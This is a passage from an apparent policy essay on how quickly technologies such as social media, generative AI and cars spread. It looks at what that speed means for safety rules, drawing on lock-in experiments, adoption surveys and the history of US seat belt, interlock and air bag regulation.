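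### Do groups stay stuck on a worse product?

Anyone can change a pension contribution without consulting colleagues, but when a product has network effects, each person's choice depends on other people's. This is how a worse product can keep its lead in Arthur's model.

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested the QWERTY story in a laboratory, where they could control which of two platforms was worse and how large a head start it had. According to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), players never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty repetitions of the contest, even when that platform had a substantial lead. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found the same when quality was the main difference between the platforms, including in cases where theory allowed both to survive. HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university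 where Hossain worked, announced that the market always goes to the superior platform, but sixty laboratory contests are not enough to establish that.

*Platform selection in the lab* (2014) replicated the original result but also found conditions in which it failed. Coordination on the better platform broke down when the experimenters raised some of the payoffs that players received when they did not coordinate. By the usual reasoning, this should have made little difference, because it changed neither a player's best reply to the others' choices nor the payoff each could be sure of. Players also did worse overall when the inferior platform started out as the only one, as any product that creates a new market does.

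A study of American college students found people stuck in another way. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users what it would take for them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The answers could have real consequences. If a computer drew a student for the study, and then a sum higher than the student's price, the student would receive that sum for quitting. The researchers put the question in three forms, with these average answers:

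| Who deactivates | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| The student, after researchers have asked all other participants at the university to quit for pay | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| The student and all other participants at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The figures show why people stay on a platform they wish did not exist. Let S be the value of using TikTok and N the value of being off it while everyone else stays on, both measured against a world without TikTok. A student who quits alone gives up S and gets N, so the payment they require is S − N. For the average user, S was −$24 and S − N was $55, which makes N −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, this student is $24 worse off staying and $79 worse off leaving alone, so staying is the sensible choice. The same calculation for Instagram gives a loss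 of $53 from leaving alone. These values are approximate because students also have friends outside their university.

Non-users also wanted the platforms gone. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), the average amount that students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok rose from $24 to $43 when non-users were included. As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same test on navigation apps, where one person's absence matters little to anyone else. Users valued those apps even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them.

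The evidence that the trap exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. The group deactivation was to go ahead only if the researchers recruited two thirds of a university's students, but the recruiting company's panel included about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Instagram participants still put the chance of the deactivation going ahead at around 45%, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it.

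Asking users directly also gave different results from measuring what they would pay. While 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, fewer users would pay (46%) than said they would prefer a world without it (57%). At least a substantial minority of users seem to be trapped on either measure, but whether most are depends on which question researchers ask.

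Hossain and Morgan found hardly any lock-in and Bursztyn and colleagues found a good deal, but the two results are compatible. The laboratory players were choosing between two platforms, and once they had all reached the better one, none had a reason to go back. The students, however, were choosing between a platform and nothing, and about 70% of users wanted payment before they would quit, even when they knew that the researchers had asked everyone else to quit too. A voluntary agreement to leave would therefore tend to break down. The people who enjoy a platform even when few others use it would return first, and as their numbers grew, the rest would feel left out again.

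Groups may switch to a safer product without any rule if the product exists, is more attractive to its users, and they can see that it is better. But if safety means that everyone uses a product less, people may want that outcome and still be unable to reach it by acting individually. In that case, a common rule such as Australia's age limit for social media can help them reach it.

Such a rule may also move the whole group to other platforms. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed American ban on TikTok, under which all users would leave at once, with one person deactivating their account. People valued other social apps substantially more under the ban, presumably because their friends would be moving there too. A rule aimed at one platform may therefore strengthen its rivals, whether or not they are safer.

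### Can a minority overturn a settled norm?

Some safety norms are shared habits, such as keeping phones out of children's bedrooms, and they can change without a new law or product. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority has to be to replace a social convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups. Members met in changing pairs and each suggested a name for a face in a photograph, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, accomplices of the researchers began insisting on a different one. Most of the other members switched to the new name when the accomplices made up about a quarter or more of the group, but smaller minorities failed to change the convention.

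A quarter of a group can prevail over the rest because people react to their own recent encounters, which vary by luck. Suppose that members use whichever name they met most often in their last 12 encounters. If 25% of their partners use the new name, a member has about a 1.4% chance of meeting it at least seven times. If only 15% do, the chance is about 0.07%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a larger minority can start a chain of switches that a smaller one cannot. But if people go by their last 50 encounters, the chance that most of those encounters favor the new name when 25% of partners use it falls to about 0.004%.

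The 25% threshold therefore applies to a convention that is a few minutes old, among people with little past experience to weigh against the newcomers. Centola and colleagues expected the critical size to vary with the setting. Changing a years-old family habit would probably take a larger minority or a stronger reason.

Later experiments support the idea of a tipping point, but many groups in them never reached one. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed participants' preferences until the group's norm no longer served it well. Anyone who broke with the norm lost money for failing to match the others. In 96% of cases, a model in which people switch once their gain exceeds this penalty correctly predicted whether the group would abandon the norm. Harmful norms often persisted.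 This happened even when participants chose the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups did change when the researchers helped members see that the others would benefit too.

Political identity can also block a change in norms. In *Group Identities Can Undermine Social Tipping After Intervention* (2022), Sönke Ehret and colleagues describe an experiment they ran around the 2020 American elections. Groups first established a norm, and the researchers then changed the incentives to favour a new one. Groups moved to the new norm quickly when the options had neutral labels, but when the options had partisan images, members kept disagreeing and losing money, even though the payoffs were the same. Advocates of a household safety norm therefore have a practical reason to keep it from becoming identified with one party.

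### Time, stakes and organised opposition

All of these experiments were short compared with the time a technology takes to spread. The laboratory contests and naming games ended within a session, and the students put a price on only four weeks without an app. The pension research, with up to five years of records, comes closest to ordinary life, and there a large early effect shrank over time.

Short experiments leave out much of what keeps people from switching technologies. Hossain and Morgan's players had no skills to relearn and no equipment to replace, unlike the typists and offices in David's account of QWERTY. The result is good evidence against the idea that expectations alone keep people on a worse product, but it is weak evidence about products that people have spent years learning or building on.

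Low stakes are a smaller problem for the research on defaults, because the pension studies involved real pay and people still left their contributions at the level their employer had set. Low stakes matter more for the tipping experiments, in which a participant who broke with the group lost a little money, whereas a parent who refuses a child the app that all their classmates use faces the consequences at home every evening.

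The experiments also lacked companies with an interest in the outcome. No platform owner in Hossain and Morgan's laboratory could cut prices, copy its rival or lobby a legislature. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a firm can profit by making life worse for people who do not use its product. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so marks the sender as someone without an iPhone. Companies can also resist defaults. The employer in the pension study did not campaign against its own default, but advertising companies stood to lose money from protective defaults on browser cookies and app tracking.

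## Surveys of how fast technologies enter homes

Surveys of whole populations can show how long a technology takes to reach most homes, which short experiments cannot. They also give a rough idea of how many people will already be using a product when a safety rule arrives. The results depend heavily on what the interviewers ask.

### What counts as use

Surveys can measure how many people own a product, have ever used it, used it in the past week or use it every day. Ownership is the right measure for a hazard built into an object, such as lead paint, because the hazard is present whether or not anyone touches it. Weekly and daily use are better measures of habit, and therefore of how strongly people would resist a change. Ownership means little for a chatbot, because most people reach it through a phone or computer they already have.

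In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults about chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used one at least occasionally, 34% several times a week or more, and 24% about once a day or more. In 2024 Pew asked instead whether people had ever used a chatbot, and 33% said they had. That figure would include anyone who had tried one and stopped.

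The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, covers generative AI of every kind, including image and video tools. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share who use it for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The closest measure of home use, their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work*, rose from 28.7% to 47.9% over the same period. That is an increase of 19.2 percentage points, compared with 17.2 for overall use.

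Most of the gap between the two surveys comes from Pew's inclusion of people aged 65 and over, only 23% of whom use chatbots. Without them, Pew's figure would be between 56% and 57%, close to the Real-Time survey's 57.9% in the same quarter. This agreement is reassuring because the Real-Time survey uses a commercial online panel, whose members may be keener on technology than the general public, whereas Pew draws its sample from postal addresses.

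The surveys differ more on daily use. About half of the chatbot users Pew surveyed said they used one at least once a day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which compares several surveys, reports that only a quarter of users use AI daily, though nearly 90% use it every week. Wording probably explains much of the difference. Pew asked "about how often" people used chatbots, while the Real-Time survey's strictest category includes only those who used AI every day of the previous week.

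Both surveys cover only adults, so neither measures use by children, whom many proposed rules aim to protect. Pew's figures suggest that many children live around the technology. Among adults aged 30 to 49, many of whom have children at home, 61% use chatbots. About 35% of adults have a smart speaker, which anyone in the room can talk to.

### How many people use a product when the rule arrives

Diffusion often follows an S-curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the end. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the usual formula, which for a product that everyone eventually adopts comes to

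share using the product = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is the year, m is the year in which half of people use it, and k is the growth constant. Each year the ratio of users to non-users is multiplied by e^k.

Suppose that a legislature notices a product when 10% of people use it, or one user for every nine non-users, and takes four years to bring a rule into force. If k is 0.2, the ratio of users to non-users grows by about 22% a year. After four years there are about 2.2 users for every nine non-users, so the rule takes effect when about 20% of people use the product. If k is 0.7, the ratio roughly doubles each year. After four years there are about 16 users for every nine non-users, and the rule takes effect when about 65% of people use the product. For the rule to take effect at 20% use of this faster-spreading product, the legislature would have to finish in about 14 months.

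The formula is only an approximation. It describes how many people use a technology, but Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-shape disappears when researchers also measure how intensively people use it. The formula also requires a guess about how many people will eventually adopt the technology, since some may never do so.

### How fast earlier technologies spread

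Growth constants can be used to compare technologies from different periods. The table gives a rough value for each technology, calculated from two points on its American adoption curve and assuming a ceiling of 100%. The electricity figures come from *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), published by CCIA, a technology industry association. The computer and internet figures come from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The other historical figures are standard estimates.

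| Technology | Earlier share | Later share | Growth constant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone (households) | 35% in 1920 | 90% in 1970 | 0.06 |
| Personal computer (people) | 20% in 1984 | 70% in 2003 | 0.12 |
| Electricity (households) | 10% around 1912 | 33% around 1922 | 0.15 |
| Car (households) | 26% in 1920 | 60% in 1930 | 0.15 |
| Internet (people) | 20% in 1997 | 60% in 2002 | 0.36 |
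| Generative AI (people aged 18 to 64) | 45% in 2024 | 62% in 2026 | 0.40 |
| Television (households) | 9% in 1950 | 87% in 1960 | 0.42 |

Counts of households and of people are not strictly comparable, since one television serves a whole family. Popular charts that plot these adoption curves together have the same weakness. One widely used data set, Our World in Data's *Technology Diffusion*, compiles figures from many separate sources. Comparing only two dates also misses changes between them, such as the fall in household telephones during the Depression. Even so, newer technologies have not always spread faster. Television spread much faster than the personal computer, probably because it was useful as soon as a family plugged it in.

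Economists who compare countries usually measure the adoption lag instead, which is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated it for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Good records of a technology's first years are rare, so they inferred the adoption date from the shape of the curve of later use. Use grows steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started late. For steam and motor merchant ships, this method gave adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

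Comin and Hobijn (2010) found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, compared with 47 years in the earlier draft. For every ten years later a technology was invented, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average, a trend that began long before digital technology. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, with 51 for the telephone, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

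These averages show that technologies now reach countries much sooner after invention, but they do not measure how quickly households then adopt them. The 4G estimate, for example, is based on the number of people within range of a network, whether or not they had a phone that could use it.

### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

The claim that generative AI is spreading faster than the internet or the personal computer did comes mainly from Bick, Blandin and Deming's 2024 paper. Nearly 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet reached 20% two years after its mass-market launch, and the personal computer took three years to reach the same level. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the AI figure for late 2024 to 45%, so part of the difference between the draft's 40% and today's 62% comes from that revision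 rather than from growth in use.

Comparisons of adoption speed depend on the year chosen as each technology's start. Bick and colleagues chose 1981 for computers, when IBM released its PC, and 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic. They based these dates partly on ChatGPT's answers about each technology's first mass-market product. They note that three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make the computer's spread look slower. Fink and colleagues, who count from invention, use 1973 for the computer and 1983 for the internet, so the internet took 14 years to reach 20% instead of two. Generative AI could also be dated earlier, from 2020, when OpenAI began offering developers access to its GPT-3 language model. Counted from then, AI took about four years to reach 40%, while the internet was at roughly 35% four years after 1995.

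Growth constants avoid this problem because they need no start date. Generative AI has recently spread at about 0.4 a year, roughly as fast as the internet did around 2000 and television did in the 1950s. The estimate would be higher if some people never adopt. In Pew's survey, 40% of non-users, or about a fifth of all adults, said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next year. If adoption levels off at 80% of adults, AI's growth constant rises to nearly 0.6.

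AI's growth was more unusual in its first months than it has been recently. If use had always grown at a rate of 0.4 a year, it would have passed 10% in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, so early growth must have been much faster. Pew found that 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, eight months after its release. If a legislature had started work when use reached 10% and needed four years, its rule would take effect around the middle of 2027. A year before that date, 62% of working-age adults were already using generative AI.

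A second objection is that AI needed no new equipment. Deming himself told the Harvard Gazette, in *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, that people could take up AI quickly because they already had computers and internet access. Apple's first computer cost $666.66 in 1976, as the newsletter The Deep View points out. AI's lead is clearest in personal use, where price matters most. In the 2024 paper, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, close to the 25% who used computers at work after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. The published version finds AI ahead at work too, whereas the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes the two technologies as equally fast.

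The comparison is thus a little like comparing how long families took to buy a television with how long they took to try a new channel. This difference weakens any inference from the speed of adoption to how much people value AI. Regulators still have just as little time to act, whatever the reason for the speed. The difference also suggests that AI products with their own hardware, such as household robots, will spread more slowly than new features in an app.

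### First use and deeper use

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that the surveys count trivial use. He called the 2024 paper a "hype case study" because its 40% figure would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a single limerick in the past month (Fortune, 2024). The paper's first estimate was that generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this into a general argument, "AI as normal technology". They separate the invention of a method, its development into products, and diffusion, in which people first try the products and later reorganise their work around them. Inventions can come quickly, but diffusion takes time because people and organisations have to change. Narayanan writes in a slide presentation that "adoption happens at human speed". Their main examples are consequential uses, such as predicting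 crime or insurance risk, for which organisations still rely on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of this delay to safety, since it is hard to test a complex model for every situation that may arise.

Later evidence from workplaces largely supports them. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their ten most important tasks they used AI for, and called adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five detailed occupations, but no single task had a usage rate above 70%. A Gallup poll reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) found that half of employees used AI at work and 13% used it daily. Organisations appear to be adopting AI more slowly than workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites Census Bureau data in which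 about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers were already using generative AI for their jobs.

The argument is weaker for homes. Families don't have purchasing departments or run validation tests, and weekly use outside work rose by 19 percentage points in less than two years. A weekly user may still ask only one question about a recipe, and none of these surveys measured how much family life depends on AI. But some harms may not require deep adoption. In a guide on their AI as Normal Technology website, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the spread of AI companions, and some harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers. These effects appeared when most organisations had barely begun to adapt.

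Adoption also differs greatly between uses of the same product. Pew found that 42% of American adults used chatbots to look for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five sought emotional support. The true figures could be higher, since people may be reluctant to admit to an interviewer that they talk to a chatbot for company. Even so, a rule on all chatbots would now affect half of adults, while a rule on companionship alone would still affect only a small minority. This makes Gaia Bernstein's case for setting age limits on AI companions early more plausible than it would seem from overall chatbot adoption, at least if teenagers show a similar pattern.

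## Cars: safety rules made after most families owned one

Most American households owned a car by 1930, and nearly 80% did by 1960, but the first federal safety standards for cars in general took effect only in 1968. Most of those standards worked, though slowly, which shows that a technology can still be made safer after it has spread. However, one well-known later requirement failed within fifteen months, and vehicle standards could not change some of the harm that cars had already done to towns and streets.

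### Why late standards could still work

American road deaths rose from about 43,400 in 1963 to around 50,000 by 1966, according to Waters, Macnabb and Brown's *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*. Manufacturers sold seat belts as an optional extra, and only 9% of cars had them in 1963. Safety campaigners, most famously Ralph Nader, drew attention to the "second collision", in which people hit the inside of their own car or are thrown out of it. Better belts and interiors could prevent many of these injuries even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

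In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers had predicted that compulsory seat belts would spoil their cars' styling, raise prices and reduce sales. They estimated the cost of the new belts at $23 to $34, while two senators who looked into it estimated about $3. Sales did not fall, and some manufacturers began to advertise their safety features.

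The standards did not require anyone to give up or alter a car they already owned. An official of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that sets them, wrote to a member of Congress that they applied "to new vehicles only" (Dyson (1974), in *FMVSS Interpretation*). The government therefore had to deal with only a small number of manufacturers rather than tens of millions of owners. The drawback was the usual delay while owners scrapped their old cars.

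*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a NHTSA study, shows the length of the delay by giving the share of cars with each safety feature year by year. In 1973, only 26% of new cars had three-point belts in the front seats, which cross both the lap and the chest. All new cars had them in 1974, but only 29% of cars on the road did in 1975. That share passed half in 1978 and reached 83% in 1984. Two later features spread at a similar pace.

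| Feature | Year in which practically all new cars had it | Share of cars on the road 5 years later | Share 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front three-point belts | 1974 | 59% | 83% |
| Rear three-point belts | 1990 | 50% | 78% |
| Frontal air bags | 1995 | 55% | 81% |

A safety feature required in new cars takes about five years to reach half the fleet and ten to reach four fifths. These figures somewhat overstate how quickly the rules spread each feature, because manufacturers had already put it in some cars before it became universal.

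Congress also extended safety rules to some cars already sold. The *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects and repair them free of charge for up to eight years after the first purchase. Until then, manufacturers could choose whether to charge. The requirement covered only cars that had a defect or did not meet the standards that applied when they were new, so the owner of a 1965 car had no right to a free collapsible steering column.

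### The seat belt interlock

Putting belts in cars did not make people wear them. NHTSA preferred passive restraints, such as air bags, which protect people without any action on their part. From January 1972, manufacturers could either install passive restraints or fit a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Many drivers silenced it by fastening the belt behind them or tying a knot in it, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of technologies meant to increase belt use.

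When passive restraints fell behind schedule, NHTSA required a stopgap. From 15 August 1973, new 1974-model cars had to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had pulled out or latched their belts. NHTSA did little testing beforehand. The Transportation Research Board could find only one study funded by the agency, which used rental cars. In that study, drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, on about 50% with a buzzer and on 56% with a buzzer and interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in a car of their own.

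Rental cars were a poor test of a device that owners might disable, since few people tamper with a car they have to return in a few days. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, had already studied privately owned cars and found that the buzzer made no detectable difference.

At first the interlock did better on the road than the trial had suggested. In 1975, Leon Robertson reported on drivers observed at 138 sites in and around six cities. Belt use was 59% in 1974 models, which had the interlock, and 28% in 1973 models, which had the buzzer. Among 1972 models it was 25% with the buzzer and 23% without. A NHTSA survey of 19 cities found a similar increase, from about 28% to 67%, but the gain shrank as more owners disconnected the device or learned to get around it.

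The comparison between the 1973 and 1974 models is weakened by a change in the belts that same year. Most 1973 cars had separate lap and shoulder belts, each with its own buckle, while every 1974 car had the more convenient three-point belt in front. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the better belt, but probably only a small part. When researchers in Phoenix later watched people drive away in rental cars of the 1975 and 1976 model years, only 12.8% of those in cars without any reminder wore lap and shoulder belts.

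Owners could legally remove the interlock. Dyson confirmed in February 1974 that buyers could have a garage modify it after they had taken delivery. Many also complained to Congress. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor quoted in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020), says Congress received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him.

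In October 1974, fourteen months after the requirement began, the U.S. Congress prohibited any federal standard that required an interlock or a continuous buzzer, or that accepted either as a way to comply. The same law banned dealers and garages from disabling safety equipment, except for these two devices. President Ford (1974), in *Statement by the President*, praised the interlock's purpose but called the device "intensely unpopular" and an "unacceptable governmental intrusion".

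The interlock failed where other standards succeeded because it required drivers to change their behavior. A collapsible steering column works without drivers noticing it, but about three quarters of drivers habitually went unbelted, and the interlock interrupted them every time they started the car. Like the yearly increases in pension contributions that many employees refused, it repeatedly gave people a new reason to opt out. The older cars already on the road cannot explain the failure, since the interlock, like the successful standards, applied only to new cars.

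### A weak rule that lasted fifty years

NHTSA replaced the interlock with a warning light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds, required in cars built after February 1975. The Transportation Research Board's 2004 review could find no evidence behind the choice of that duration. NHTSA then tested the new system in the Phoenix study, with 818 rental cars and 5,429 observations of drivers. With the chime and light, 13.1% wore lap and shoulder belts, against 12.8% with no reminder. A reminder light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, combined with a sensor that was harder to fool, did better. The ineffective chime was still the federal requirement when the review came out.

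In 2012, Congress told NHTSA to begin work on a seat-belt warning for rear seats. NHTSA issued the rule in January 2025. The rule also strengthened the driver's warning and extended it to the front passenger. The first stage of the new front-seat warning must sound for at least 30 seconds, but it can stop sooner if the person buckles up or leaves the seat, or if a second warning begins. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save about 50 lives and prevent more than 500 injuries a year once fully in effect.

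Manufacturers were to comply with the seat belt reminder rule by September 2026 for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats. They objected that they usually need two to three years to validate new software on a single model. In April 2026, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) moved both dates to 1 September 2028. Many cars already have better reminders that their makers installed voluntarily, but the legal minimum dating from 1975 will have lasted 53 years.

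This supports Dickinson's point that rules, as well as products, can become hard to change. The interlock annoyed millions of people and lasted little over a year, while the chime bothered almost nobody and stayed for decades, so a safety rule's survival is poor evidence that it works.

### Belt laws and air bags

While the United States was trying buzzers and interlocks, parts of Australia and then of Canada made it an offence not to wear a seat belt. By the late 1990s, belt use was about 60% in the United States and close to or above 90% in Australia, Canada and western Europe. Waters and colleagues attribute the lower American rate partly to manufacturers, who had publicly called belts ugly and questioned their safety, and partly to resentment of the interlock. Their explanation is plausible, but American belt laws also came later and many were weaker, which could explain much of the gap.

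State seat belt laws grew out of a dispute over air bags. NHTSA ordered passive restraints, such as air bags, in 1977, the Reagan administration cancelled the order, and the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, told manufacturers to start installing passive restraints in 1987 models and to have them in every car by the 1990 model year. She offered to drop the requirement if states with two thirds of the population had belt laws by April 1989. The car industry, which had resisted belts in the 1960s, then lobbied state legislatures to make people wear them.

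New York passed the first state law requiring seat belt use in 1984, and by 1992 such laws covered 93% of the population. But too many of them failed to meet Dole's conditions, often because the fine was too low, so manufacturers had to install passive restraints as well. The laws met fierce opposition, and a Michigan legislator who proposed one received letters comparing him to Hitler, but most states kept their laws.

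Laws requiring people to wear seat belts improved safety much faster than any equipment standard had. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988. Most of that increase came from people who began to use belts that had been in their cars for years. A belt law applies to a ten-year-old car as much as to a new one, so it can take effect before owners replace their cars. These laws depended on the earlier equipment standards, which had put belts in the cars.

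Enforcement made a considerable difference to belt use. A "primary" law lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while a "secondary" law lets them issue a ticket only after stopping the driver for something else. In 2002 belt use was 80% in states with primary laws and 69% in the remaining states. States that chose primary laws might have had more careful drivers to begin with, but a study cited in *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, found that belt use rose 14% in states that switched from secondary to primary laws. North Carolina's "Click It or Ticket" campaign, which combined publicity with visible policing, became a model for other states in the 1990s.

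Passive restraints had a less orderly history. Many manufacturers first chose automatic belts, which were cheaper than air bags. About 40% of new cars had them in 1990 and 1991. Most kinds positioned only the shoulder belt automatically, and many people forgot to fasten the separate lap belt. Regulators also required a release, which made the automatic belts easy to disconnect. Manufacturers soon moved to air bags, which work without the occupant's help.

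Some early air bags could injure or kill children in the front seat. General Motors had warned of this risk in 1979, but Waters and colleagues think the industry's exaggerated attacks on seat belts had damaged its credibility. Manufacturers redesigned the bags from the 1998 model year, but 17% of cars on the road in 2012 still had the original type. Because people replace cars slowly, flawed safety equipment stays in use for years and the benefits of new equipment are delayed.

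### How many lives the changes saved

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 115 lives in 1960, when a few people wore lap belts, 27,621 in 2012, and 613,501 over the whole period. He started with the people who died in crashes and calculated how many more would have died in less safe cars.

Suppose that 381 belted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars that have air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Earlier NHTSA studies found that, in such crashes, air bags cut the risk of death by 25.3%, three-point belts by 42% and the steering columns by 12.1%. The model removes these features one at a time, starting with the newest:

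- without air bags, 381 / (1 − 0.253) = 510 deaths
- without belts as well, 510 / (1 − 0.42) = 879 deaths
- without the steering columns as well, 879 / (1 − 0.121) = 1,000 deaths

The three features together therefore saved 619 lives, which the model divides into 129 for air bags, 369 for belts and 121 for steering columns. Removing the features in another order would change these three numbers but not the total.

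The results include lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before any standard required it, and by improvements that no standard ever required, so they do not measure the effect of federal standards alone. Seat belts account for 15,485 of the 27,621 lives saved in 2012, and the seat belt figure depends on the state laws and campaigns that led people to wear them.

Vehicle occupant deaths per mile travelled fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to vehicle technology and a further 57% reduction to everything else, including better roads, less drunk driving, better emergency medicine and changes in who drives. Multiplying the remaining risks (0.44 × 0.43) gives about 0.19, or 19% of the original rate.

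### Whether drivers take more risks in safer cars

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of the federal standards. He reasoned that people who feel better protected may drive faster or pay less attention. He used trends from before the standards to predict later deaths, and found that the actual numbers up to 1972 were no lower than predicted. Accidents killed fewer occupants than expected, but more accidents and more pedestrian deaths seemed to offset this.

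Peltzman's data ended too early for a fair test of the safety standards. By Kahane's estimate, safety technology prevented only about 5% of potential occupant deaths in 1972, because so many older cars were still in use. An effect that small is hard to detect in national trends. Robertson also objected that Peltzman's totals included motorcycles and other vehicles that the car standards did not cover.

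States introduced belt laws at different times, which gave later researchers a better test. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that higher belt use reduced deaths among car occupants without a significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. But they found that belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated.

Kahane's method could exaggerate the benefit of belts if belted drivers take more risks. If belts halve the chance of dying in a crash but belted drivers have 20% more serious crashes, 600 people die (half of 1,200) where 1,000 would have died without belts. Kahane's method would double the 600 deaths to estimate that 1,200 people would have died without belts, which gives 600 lives saved instead of the true 400.

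Kahane's long-run figures still make it unlikely that riskier driving cancelled out the whole gain from safer vehicles. Between 1983 and 2012, the risk due to vehicles fell by about half. If drivers had cancelled out that gain, the risk due to everything else should have roughly doubled, but it fell by about 16%. A partial offset is harder to rule out. Drunk driving declined and emergency care improved over those years, so we would expect a larger fall. Kahane attributes the difference to demographic and economic trends, but some of it could be due to riskier driving.

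How much drivers compensate for a safety feature by driving less carefully probably depends on whether they notice it. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with antilock brakes drove less carefully and had about as many accidents as those without. A stronger door latch probably has less effect on how people drive, because they can't feel the difference as they can with better brakes.

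### Streets and the need to drive

People inside cars and light trucks account for 99.5% of the lives saved in Kahane's total. The standards did far less for people outside these vehicles, who had lost much of their claim to the street in the 1920s.

The historian Peter Norton describes how this happened in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). At the start of the twentieth century, people walked and children played in American city streets, and when cars began to kill them in large numbers, many residents blamed the drivers. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a local law requiring every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against it, and voters rejected it. In the following years, the industry and its allies promoted the idea that streets were mainly for motor traffic and that a pedestrian who crossed in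 the wrong place was a "jaywalker", and cities wrote this idea into their traffic rules.

Perhaps a third of American households owned a car in 1923, so Cincinnati voted well before cars had finished spreading. Nobody can know whether a speed limiter would have survived if voters had approved it, and the interlock gives some reason for doubt. But the decisions about streets lasted. Planners went on to build suburbs where homes were a long drive from shops and work, and standards for new cars could not shorten those distances.

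Kahane's figures show that as Americans came to depend on cars, increased driving offset much of the fall in the death rate. Americans drove cars and light trucks 662 billion miles in 1960 and 2,653 billion in 2012, a fourfold increase, while the population grew by about three quarters. The death rate per mile fell by 81%, but annual occupant deaths fell by only 23%, from 28,183 to 21,696. At the 2012 death rate, the miles driven in 1960 would have led to about 5,400 deaths.

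Street design can be reversed, and Dutch cities have rebuilt many of their streets for cyclists and pedestrians since the 1970s. But this takes decades of public works, street by street, and cannot rely on owners replacing an old product with a safer one.

### Automatic braking and impaired drivers

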